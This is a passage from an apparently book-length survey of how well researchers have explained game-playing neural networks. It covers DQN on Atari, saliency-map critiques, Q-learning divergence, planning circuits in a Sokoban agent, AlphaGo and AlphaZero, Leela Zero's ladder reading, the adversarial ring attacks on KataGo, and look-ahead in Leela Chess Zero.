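Suppose the agent's estimate for "move left" is 2.0. It moves left, the ball breaks a brick for 1 point, and the best estimate in the new state is 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3.0 = 3.7$, which is 1.7 above the old estimate. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the new estimate is 2.17. Using an estimate within the target is called bootstrapping, and over repeated updates it lets a reward change the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it.

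For a small game, the agent could keep its estimates in a table, but Atari games have far too many possible screens, so DQN computes the estimates with a network. The input is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the output is one $Q$ value for each joystick action. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes moves at random to discover alternatives.

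Training on a game differs from training on labelled photographs because successive frames are nearly identical and the targets change whenever the network's weights do. DeepMind used two techniques to address these problems. The first, experience replay, stores the last million steps of play and trains the network on random samples of them. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for it: the network can learn from each step many times, random sampling breaks up runs of similar frames, and mixing old and new play prevents feedback loops. For instance, an agent that currently prefers going left would otherwise train almost entirely on play from the left of the screen. DeepMind added the second technique, the target network, in the 2015 version. It is an older copy of the network that calculates the targets and is updated only at intervals, so correcting an estimate does not immediately change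 its target.

The 2013 paper compared average scores on seven games with those of an expert human who had played each for about two hours.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

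DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game, except that in Space Invaders the agent saw every third frame instead of every fourth, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible at the usual setting. Relative to the human, DQN did worst on games that need long-term strategy. In February 2015, *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, extended the results to 49 games and reported that DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them.

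### Looking inside the players

The first attempt to explain DQN appeared in the paper that introduced it. Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's value estimate during a few seconds of Seaquest, a submarine game. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. This pattern is sensible, but it describes only the network's output.

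The *Nature* paper looked one layer deeper, at the activations of DQN's last hidden layer during Space Invaders. It mapped them using t-SNE, which lays out long lists of numbers as points on a flat map and tries to keep similar lists close together. Neighbouring points often had similar predicted values, even where the screens looked different. This gives a grade 1 description of DQN itself after 1 year 2 months. The description is modest because each value estimate is a weighted sum of these activations, so some grouping by value was almost bound to appear.

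In *Graying the Black Box* (2016), Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor grouped an agent's states into clusters and described its play as moves between them, which gave a simplified model of its strategy. They also discussed tunnelling, a well-known strategy of strong agents in Breakout. The agent hits the same part of the wall until the ball breaks through, and the ball then bounces behind the bricks and scores quickly.

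*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used saliency maps to get closer to the reasons for an agent's choices. The researchers blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. They trained their agents with A3C rather than DQN, so the network output a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value. One agent beat the built-in Pong opponent with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching the games, the researchers had thought the agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen. According to the map, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed routine that worked because this opponent always behaves the same way.

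Greydanus and colleagues also tested the maps on agents whose strategy they already knew. They added pixels to the screen that showed an expert's preferred move, trained agents that relied on this hint, and found that the maps helped non-experts notice the reliance. A saliency map can evidently show that an agent relies on a particular patch of screen. The Pong interpretation requires more than that, because it is a claim about what the agent has learned to do with the patch.

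### What happens when the bricks move

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how far such interpretations had been tested. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that rested on saliency maps. Forty of them explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

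Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own, including the popular idea about tunnels, which they wrote in the same style as the 46 claims but without retesting those claims. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of the games, to change the game itself. Toybox can move a wall, an enemy or a score and then draw the correct screen for the new situation, whereas blurring a patch creates a screen that the game could never produce. Their agents used A2C, a close relative of A3C.

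The hypothesis about Breakout was that the agent recognises a partly dug tunnel and aims at it. In the original frame, the tunnel was highly salient. An agent with a general concept of a tunnel should treat it much the same wherever it is, so the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle with it did not restore the original pattern, nor did mirroring the whole scene. What the agent had learned therefore depended heavily on location. It may have learned a habit of digging in one place, which is a narrower skill than aiming at tunnels.

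In Amidar, a maze game, the score display was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less, sometimes much less, so the display did affect its play. But the display's saliency hardly changed, even when the agent behaved quite differently, and it correlated only weakly with the loss of reward (coefficients of 0.04 to 0.27).

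The tests did not support the third hypothesis, that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them, although it had looked right to people watching the videos. In 1,000 frames of play, saliency had no consistent relation to an enemy's distance, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

All three hypotheses failed when tested. With only three cases from two games, chosen for being striking or popular, the researchers could not estimate how often such claims in the literature are wrong. The results still count against the method, because each claim had seemed reasonable to people who knew the games well. Adebayo and colleagues had already shown that some saliency maps barely depend on a classifier's weights. Here the maps did depend on the network, but people still drew the wrong conclusions from them.

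Neurons were a more promising place to look, and *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) had made them easier to study by collecting agents trained with seven algorithms, including DQN, on 55 games. In an agent trained with Ape-X, a DQN variant, the researchers found a neuron that responds to submarines in Seaquest. Some agents also had edge detectors in their first layers, but these were never as crisp as those in image classifiers, possibly because Atari graphics are so simple.

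In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton, Cammarata, Olah and colleagues reported causal evidence from an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with endless computer-generated levels. They identified features for coins, enemies and obstacles, then edited the weights so that the agent could no longer detect one kind of hazard. The agent began to fail at that hazard in particular. This is grade 2 evidence, 6 years 11 months after DQN, but it concerns a different agent that learned a different game by a different method. Agents trained on fewer levels had features that were harder to interpret, and the researchers suggested that interpretable features need varied training data. If they are right, Atari games were poorly suited to this research because they show much the same screens again and again.

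### Why the estimates do not explode

DQN combines three features that together can make its estimates of future reward grow without limit. It bootstraps, which means that it updates its estimates using other estimates. It uses one set of weights for all states, so correcting one estimate shifts others. It also learns off-policy, which means that it learns about the best play from data produced by a different way of playing. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

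van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the danger with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. There are two states, and the first leads to the second. A single weight $w$ gives both estimates: $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If the agent only ever updates the first state, each correction is

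$$\Delta w = \alpha(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting weight of 1, the weight becomes 1.098, then about 1.21, and passes 10,000 within 100 updates. Each update that raises the first estimate toward its target also raises the target by about twice as much. If the agent also updated the second state's estimate as often as it visits that state, those updates would pull the weight back to zero.

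Because of results like this, most researchers had kept to linear estimators, which are simpler and have better convergence guarantees. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, DQN's success prompted experiments on when such training converges. Mnih and colleagues had seen no divergence in any of their runs, but said they had no theoretical guarantee against it.

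Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The researchers called it soft divergence when estimates rose above 100. This happened in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, and some estimates passed a million. Yet no run diverged without limit, and the inflated estimates typically came back down to plausible sizes. The two-state example behaves the same way if it gains a second adjustable number, which suggests that flexible networks can often recover from inflated estimates.

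The study also supported using a target network, since the two methods that took their target values from a separate copy of the network were the most stable. Including more real rewards in the target before bootstrapping also helped. With plain Q-learning, soft divergence fell from 94% of runs with one real reward to 21% with ten. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can keep states apart, but with plain Q-learning larger networks diverged more often (67% of runs against 53%), although they also played better.

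Replay is harder to reconcile with its original justification. Mnih and colleagues used it partly to prevent divergence, but stored play comes from older versions of the agent, so replay makes learning more off-policy, which is one part of the triad. When van Hasselt and colleagues sampled stored play more unevenly, which moves the data even further from the agent's current play, soft divergence became more frequent.

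Theory followed DQN slowly. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved that training converges with a modified target network and a penalty on large weights, but only for linear estimators. A result for neural networks came in July 2024, when Gallici, Fellows and colleagues removed both the target network and the large replay store in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*.

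Their analysis asks whether the average update always moves the weights closer to a point where the updates stop. Take any direction in which the weights might change, and let $g(x)$ be the rate at which the estimate for situation $x$ changes along it. One part of their condition, the part that off-policy learning can break, is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(x')\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2] < 0$$

where $x'$ is the situation that follows $x$. In the two-state example $g$ is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second, so the left side is $2\gamma - 1$. That is the growth factor from before, and it is positive whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one half. If the agent learned from its own current play, $x$ and $x'$ would in the long run be the same mix of situations, and the left side would be negative.

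Gallici and colleagues avoid the problem by using LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales a layer's activations for each input to a fixed overall size. This prevents any situation from having far larger activations than the one before it, whichever policy produced the data. A small penalty on the last layer's weights removes what remains of the off-policy term. A second term, which comes from the network's curvature, shrinks as the layer gets wider, so training converges if the network is wide enough. The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting estimates are correct.

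The PQN algorithm plays many copies of a game at once and learns from the newest steps, without a replay buffer. It reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 Atari games. LayerNorm improved performance significantly on a ten-game subset. Adding back a million-step replay buffer gave the same final scores but took about six times as long to train.

So replay and the target network are not necessary for stable deep Q-learning. The 2013 rationale may still be right about DQN, which had no LayerNorm and needed another source of stability. Parallel games also partly substitute for replay, because a batch drawn from many games is more varied than a run of frames from one. But Gallici and colleagues report that PQN is stable with a single copy of the game too, which makes it hard to argue that a large memory of old play is essential. The first convergence proof for a deep network of this general kind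 came 10 years 7 months after December 2013, and it covers a redesigned successor. The best explanation of the original DQN is still the experimental one from 2018.

### A player that makes plans

The fullest account of how an agent trained by reward chooses its moves is of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Good play seems to require planning because the player can't pull. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and the puzzle is lost.

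In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to play Sokoban without building in any planning. Like DQN, the agent was model-free, meaning it had no simulator in which to try out moves. Its network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. The agent solved 99% of new puzzles of the standard difficulty. The researchers judged planning by behaviour. The agent coped with unfamiliar boards, learned from relatively few puzzles, and solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. A large collection of rules of thumb might conceivably do all that, and the researchers deliberately left the agent's inner workings out of their definition of planning.

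Evidence about what happens inside these agents took five years or more to appear. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained a similar network and found that the benefit from extra time appeared early, within 70 million training steps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations at a single square, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. These probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. Their combined predictions for all the squares formed connected paths from boxes to targets, which grew from both ends and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the agent into following a different plan by writing that plan into the activations.

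Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found the plan without probes and traced how the weights build it. A channel is one of the network's 96 grids of activations, with one number for each square. In a "down" channel, a high number on a square means that a box standing there will get pushed down. Take an invented board of five by five squares, with a box at row 2, column 2 and a target at row 4, column 4. One complete plan looks like this, with the arrows from the "down" and "right" channels drawn together:

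| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | | |
| 2 | | box ↓ | | | |
| 3 | | ↓ | | | |
| 4 | | → | → | target | |
| 5 | | | | | |

The network starts with fragments of a plan. Filters that detect boxes and targets switch on "down" and "right" at the box's square. They also switch on "right" just left of the target and "down" just above it, since a push from either square would move the box onto the target. Other filters, called plan extension kernels, lengthen each fragment by about a square at a time. For example, "down" at row 2 spreads forwards to row 3, while "right" at column 3 spreads backwards to column 2. Weaker kernels connect fragments that point in different directions, so the downward and rightward fragments join at the corner.

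The other route, right and then down, grows in the same way. If there is a wall at row 2, column 4, where that route turns, it adds negative activation to the path, and the same extension kernels carry this back towards the box, erasing the route step by step. If both routes are open, the channels for "down" and "right" suppress each other at the box's square until the slightly stronger one wins. The extension kernels then spread the decision along the rest of the path. Other channels plan the agent's walk around the box and pick out the next move from the square where it stands.

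Taufeeque and colleagues tested the parts separately. Erasing the memory held in the 59 channels that carry paths cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. By changing the box channels, they made the agent take a different move of their choosing 86% of the time. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels on a board with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active, as the account predicts. They also got an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 board by strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, so that longer paths would hold together. They found the main components in four other networks that they had trained from different random weights.

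That account is grade 3, about six years after Guez and colleagues' paper, and it explains the behaviour that made the agent interesting. The account of the curve circuit in InceptionV1 did not do the same for that network. The agent's account is still partial, and 21 of the channels have no label. The agent was also easier to study because its activations are laid out like the board and a plan can be drawn on the board with arrows. An Atari agent's plans, if it has any, may not match the screen as closely. Chess networks, in which researchers have also found signs of look-ahead, are a harder case.

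### The player nobody went back to

None of these studies gives a step-by-step account of how an Atari DQN chooses its moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues mention none in their survey of earlier mechanistic work. The case therefore counts as censored at grade 3, with a lag of at least 13 years. If the Sokoban agent were used as a substitute, the lag would be more than 11 years, but the two agents have little in common beyond learning from reward without a model of the game.

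The long lag in explaining DQN may owe as much to neglect as to difficulty. The 2013 network has about 680,000 weights, roughly 1% of AlexNet's, so size is not the obstacle. As early as 2018, Such and colleagues blamed incentives, noting that papers with record scores attract citations and that far less work had gone into what the agents learn. There were also practical difficulties, since training an agent was expensive and every algorithm had its own software. People share and study trained image classifiers because they are useful for other tasks, but there was little anyone could do with a trained Atari player except watch it play. Such and colleagues' collection of trained agents removed much of the practical difficulty, but by then DQN was no longer the best Atari player. Other training methods became standard, and much of the interpretability work went to language models.

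## AlphaGo and AlphaZero (2016 and 2017)

In January 2016 DeepMind reported in *Nature* that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, five games to none. Two months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and was stronger, although it was trained without human games. In December 2017 AlphaZero learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go, again from only the rules and games against itself.

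Chess programs had been stronger than people since the late 1990s, but they judged positions by rules that people had written. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level without such rules. The lag therefore starts in January 2016 for Go and in December 2017 for chess.

### How the networks and the search fit together

DQN chooses each move with a single pass through its network. AlphaGo adds a tree search, which is ordinary software that tries out sequences of moves on an internal board. There are too many sequences to try them all, so two networks guide the search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the search spends most of its time on the probable ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to play every sequence to the end. AlphaZero merges the two networks into one with two outputs.

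The search adds one position to its tree at a time. It starts from the current position and, at each position $s$ on the way down, follows the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the number of tries for all moves combined. $Q$ is the average value estimate of the positions the search has reached through the move, and $c$ is a constant.

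Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average of 0.50, so it scores $0.50 + 0.6 \times 10/81 \approx 0.57$. The policy network gave move B a probability of only 0.02, but the one try of B returned 0.60. B scores $0.60 + 0.02 \times 10/2 = 0.70$, so the search tries it next. If B's average stays high, the search keeps returning to it. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

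In AlphaZero the search also supplies the training data. The program plays against itself, and training then shifts the policy output towards the search's choices and the value output towards the results of the games. A better network makes the search better, which in turn gives the network better targets. (The first AlphaGo started by imitating human experts instead.)

DeepMind published this design in enough detail for volunteers to rebuild the programs. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) describes Leela Zero as an exact replication of AlphaGo Zero, apart from one extra input that marks whose turn it is. Leela Chess Zero is the equivalent for chess. KataGo, released in 2019, improved on the design and became the strongest open Go program.

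DeepMind did not release the weights of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, which kept outsiders from studying the originals. But the learned knowledge stayed opaque mainly because the weights of such networks are hard to interpret. Anyone could download Leela Zero's 47 million weights, and they were no easier to interpret than AlexNet's. The published design specifies how the search uses the networks' estimates, but it doesn't explain why a network rates one position at 0.50 and another at 0.60.

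### Explaining move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against Lee. It placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long thought it a mistake to play there because it lets the opponent take the territory between the stone and the edge. Commentators at first suspected an error. People have since explained the move in two ways, but a third explanation is still missing.

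The simplest explanation for move 37 is that it came out ahead in AlphaGo's search. DeepMind's engineers could look up how often the search had tried each move and with what results. By their account, AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000, so it presumably chose the move because of positions further down the search tree.

A Go player can also explain what the move achieves. It gives up territory at the side in return for influence over the centre, which proved valuable later in the game. This explanation is useful to people learning Go, but it would apply equally if a person had played the move, so it doesn't show how the program chose it.

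Neither account explains how the network came to rate the resulting positions so highly. An explanation would require knowing which features of the board its layers detected and how it combined them into an estimate. Nobody has published one, and outsiders cannot attempt it without the 2016 weights. Both accounts would fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria, since the search record concerns the software around the network and the player's account only states a purpose. Much of what people call understanding AlphaGo consists of these two kinds of account.

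### How Leela Zero reads ladders

In a March 2023 study of Leela Zero, Du looked for the missing kind of explanation in a much simpler situation: the ladder, a chase across the board. The attacker leaves the defender's stones with one liberty (an adjacent empty point), the defender extends, and the attacker closes in again, forming a staircase of stones. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses all the chased stones. But if another of the defender's stones is already in the path, the chased stones can connect to it and escape.

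Human beginners quickly learn to judge ladders, but this is so hard for neural networks that many Go programs, including the first AlphaGo, used a separate hand-written routine. Leela Zero had no such routine but could still judge simple ladders. On 50 pairs of boards, its policy output typically gave the ladder move a probability of about 40% if the ladder's path was clear and 3% if a stone blocked it.

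To find where this judgement came from, Du used activation patching. This intervention copies some of the activations from one run of the network into another. Here the copied activations came from the blocked board, and the network was otherwise processing the clear one. If $p$ is the probability of the ladder move, the effect of a patch is

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{clear}}}{\log p_{\text{blocked}} - \log p_{\text{clear}}}$$

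An effect of 100% means the network treats the clear ladder exactly as if it were blocked. Patching channel 118 of the network's 256 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, roughly a fall from 40% to 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

The network also forms this judgement early. Information can travel only two points across the board per layer, so on one of Du's boards nothing about the blocking stone could reach the start of the ladder before layer 4. Channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards by that layer. That leaves too few layers to play out the ladder step by step, and Du concluded that the network uses a simple heuristic. Patching showed that a few channels that seemed to play out the ladder had no causal role, so a researcher who looked only at pictures of the channels would probably have reported an internal search.

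This evidence meets grade 2 but not grade 3. Channel 118 stays active when Du moves a stone so that there is no ladder, so it responds to something in the way and doesn't explain how the network recognises the ladder. Du tried to trace how the channel forms and found 154 important combinations of layer and channel, which together accounted for only 31.5% of the ladder judgement. The study covered only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, although the other three appear to have similar channels.

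Du had more success with a smaller question. Du found from the weights that Leela Zero stores its estimate for passing mainly along the top edge of the board, with a weaker contribution from the third row from the bottom. So Du predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in a position with its best moves in that third row than in the same position turned on its side. The probability of passing was two to three times as high, although the two positions are equivalent in Go.

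### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues posted a way to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). They trained an attacking program much as DeepMind had trained AlphaZero, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The program could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

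The researchers' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. After they blocked this with a hard-coded rule, a second attacker exploited a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
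| None (network only) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Against the attacker, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker plays badly and loses to amateurs.

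Kellin Pelrine, the group's Go expert, learned the trick from the game records. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Others have since used the ring against several more leading programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

Wang and colleagues also briefly examined KataGo's internals, comparing its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and had a gap in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Further training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This identifies channels to investigate, but the researchers did not intervene on them, so it remains a grade 1 finding. Du guesses that the attack works because the network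 miscounts the liberties of a large circular group.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the result in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The original attacker no longer won, but a retrained one beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when the network searched 4,096 positions per move. Another attacker beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. Both attackers still used rings, with small variations in shape that a person would hardly notice.

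Tseng and colleagues then put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version resisted the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. The researchers also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a network without convolutional layers, and it lost to rings too. This rules out the explanation that convolution causes the problem because each filter covers only a small patch of the board. They now suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same blind spots.

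### Nearly seven years without a warning

The attack came almost seven years after AlphaGo's debut. By then professionals had studied with such programs daily for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring. Experts could hardly doubt that some weakness existed, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, but no one had said that large rings would be the problem. In concurrent work, Timbers and colleagues had also trained an opponent that beat a private replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with a modest amount of search.

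If understanding a network includes being able to predict its behaviour, as Sharkey and colleagues hold, this failure suggests that KataGo was not understood. A good account of how KataGo decides whether a group of stones is safe should predict what happens when the group forms a ring. The missing prediction is not conclusive by itself, because someone could have had such an account without applying it to rings, but no such account existed. Another program found the weakness by trial and error, and four years later the best available explanation is still a guess about liberties and a few channels that may be involved.

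Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. The aim was to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to 천 (2026), *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*.

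The conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game he chose a long standard opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. According to 羊城晚报, strong players do best to avoid fights with an AI, because they have to assume it has already worked out the consequences.

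Shin's win is good evidence that people can learn a great deal from machine play, though the best human player still needed a head start and a plan for avoiding trouble. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. Knowing one flaw in the network gave a far greater advantage than years of studying its good moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) approaches the same subject by using KataGo's estimates to measure how strongly groups of stones affect each other, but it does not explain how the network itself works.

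### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess research began with a more basic question, whether a program that had never seen a human game would have anything in common with human thinking. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues could study AlphaZero itself in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) because most of them worked at DeepMind and Google. The team also included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

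Researchers trained probes to read a long list of human chess concepts, such as king safety and the presence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), from AlphaZero's activations at every layer and at many points in training. Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the raw board, which suggests that the network was computing something relevant. Most appeared at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing fastest. The count of pieces explained its evaluations best at first, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

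McGrath and colleagues followed the network from its random starting weights, so they could also compare the trained network with an untrained one, which many probing studies don't do. They state that their results are still only correlations.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, turned the question round and looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The work, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2025, represents a concept as a direction $v$ in the space of a layer's activations. To find one, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a line that it rejected, and solved

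$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^{+}_t \ge v \cdot z^{-}_t \text{ at each step } t$$

where $z^{+}_t$ and $z^{-}_t$ are the activations along the chosen and the rejected line. The quantity being minimised is the sum of the absolute values in $v$, which pushes most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple.

Most directions that pass this test are uninteresting, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They kept only those that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They also required that another network that didn't know the concept could learn it from examples and then do better on related positions.

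Four of the world's leading grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and calculations, and tried again on new puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue an attack on the king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying such examples.

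Four players is a very small sample, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate learning the concept from getting used to the puzzles. The result is still impressive because the grandmasters received no verbal description and had to work out the idea from examples. Schut and colleagues found a systematic way to get the kind of explanation a Go player would give of move 37, an account of what the move is for, but they did not explain how AlphaZero computes the concept.

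### Looking ahead without a search

The search in a chess program looks ahead by design, but the network is also a strong player without it. The network could have learned a huge collection of rules of thumb, or some way of considering future moves within a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested for look-ahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with the search switched off.

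That network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In their running example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black must take it, and White then moves a rook to h4 and delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should contain information about the rook's arrival before White plays the first move.

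Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They replaced the activations of one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board on which the winning move no longer works. Patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the destination of the first move and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

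An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. Blocking that connection, one number out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

There is strong evidence that future moves affect the network's choice in these puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that how the network works out those moves is still unclear. They selected difficult positions that the network got right. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* accepts the measurements as a starting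 point but disputes that they reveal an algorithm or a form of reasoning.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found effects from the fifth and even the seventh move, though the seventh seems close to the limit. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, so it apparently considers alternatives. The results also varied widely between types of puzzle, so a single mechanism for all look-ahead seems unlikely. The layer 12 head, for example, was important when the opponent captured on the square of the first move but much less so otherwise.

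### The right answer in the wrong layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) studied the same network on puzzles it fails to solve. They fed the activations from each layer through the final output stage to see which move the network would have chosen had it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the full network played a different one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 45.6% of which were forced checkmates.

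The look-ahead itself was still working. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests by Jenner and colleagues, the future moves of the winning line were again present, readable and causally important. Later layers overrode them, giving increasing weight to safety. The winning move was a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten.

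This makes a grade 2 result harder to interpret. Jenner and colleagues correctly identified something that influences the network's choice, but anyone who inferred that the network plays the best line it has found would have been wrong thousands of times. An explanation of how the network picks a move must include the look-ahead, the tendency toward safer moves, and whatever determines the move when the two conflict.

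The most ambitious attempt at such an account is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which approximates every layer of a newer Leela network with a simpler one in which only a few features are active at a time. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one kind of thing. Features that replaced the network's neurons averaged 4.15 out of 5 and those that replaced its attention heads averaged 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the neurons themselves. The neurons' low score fits poorly with Cammarata's claim that neurons are already clean, though he was writing about other networks.

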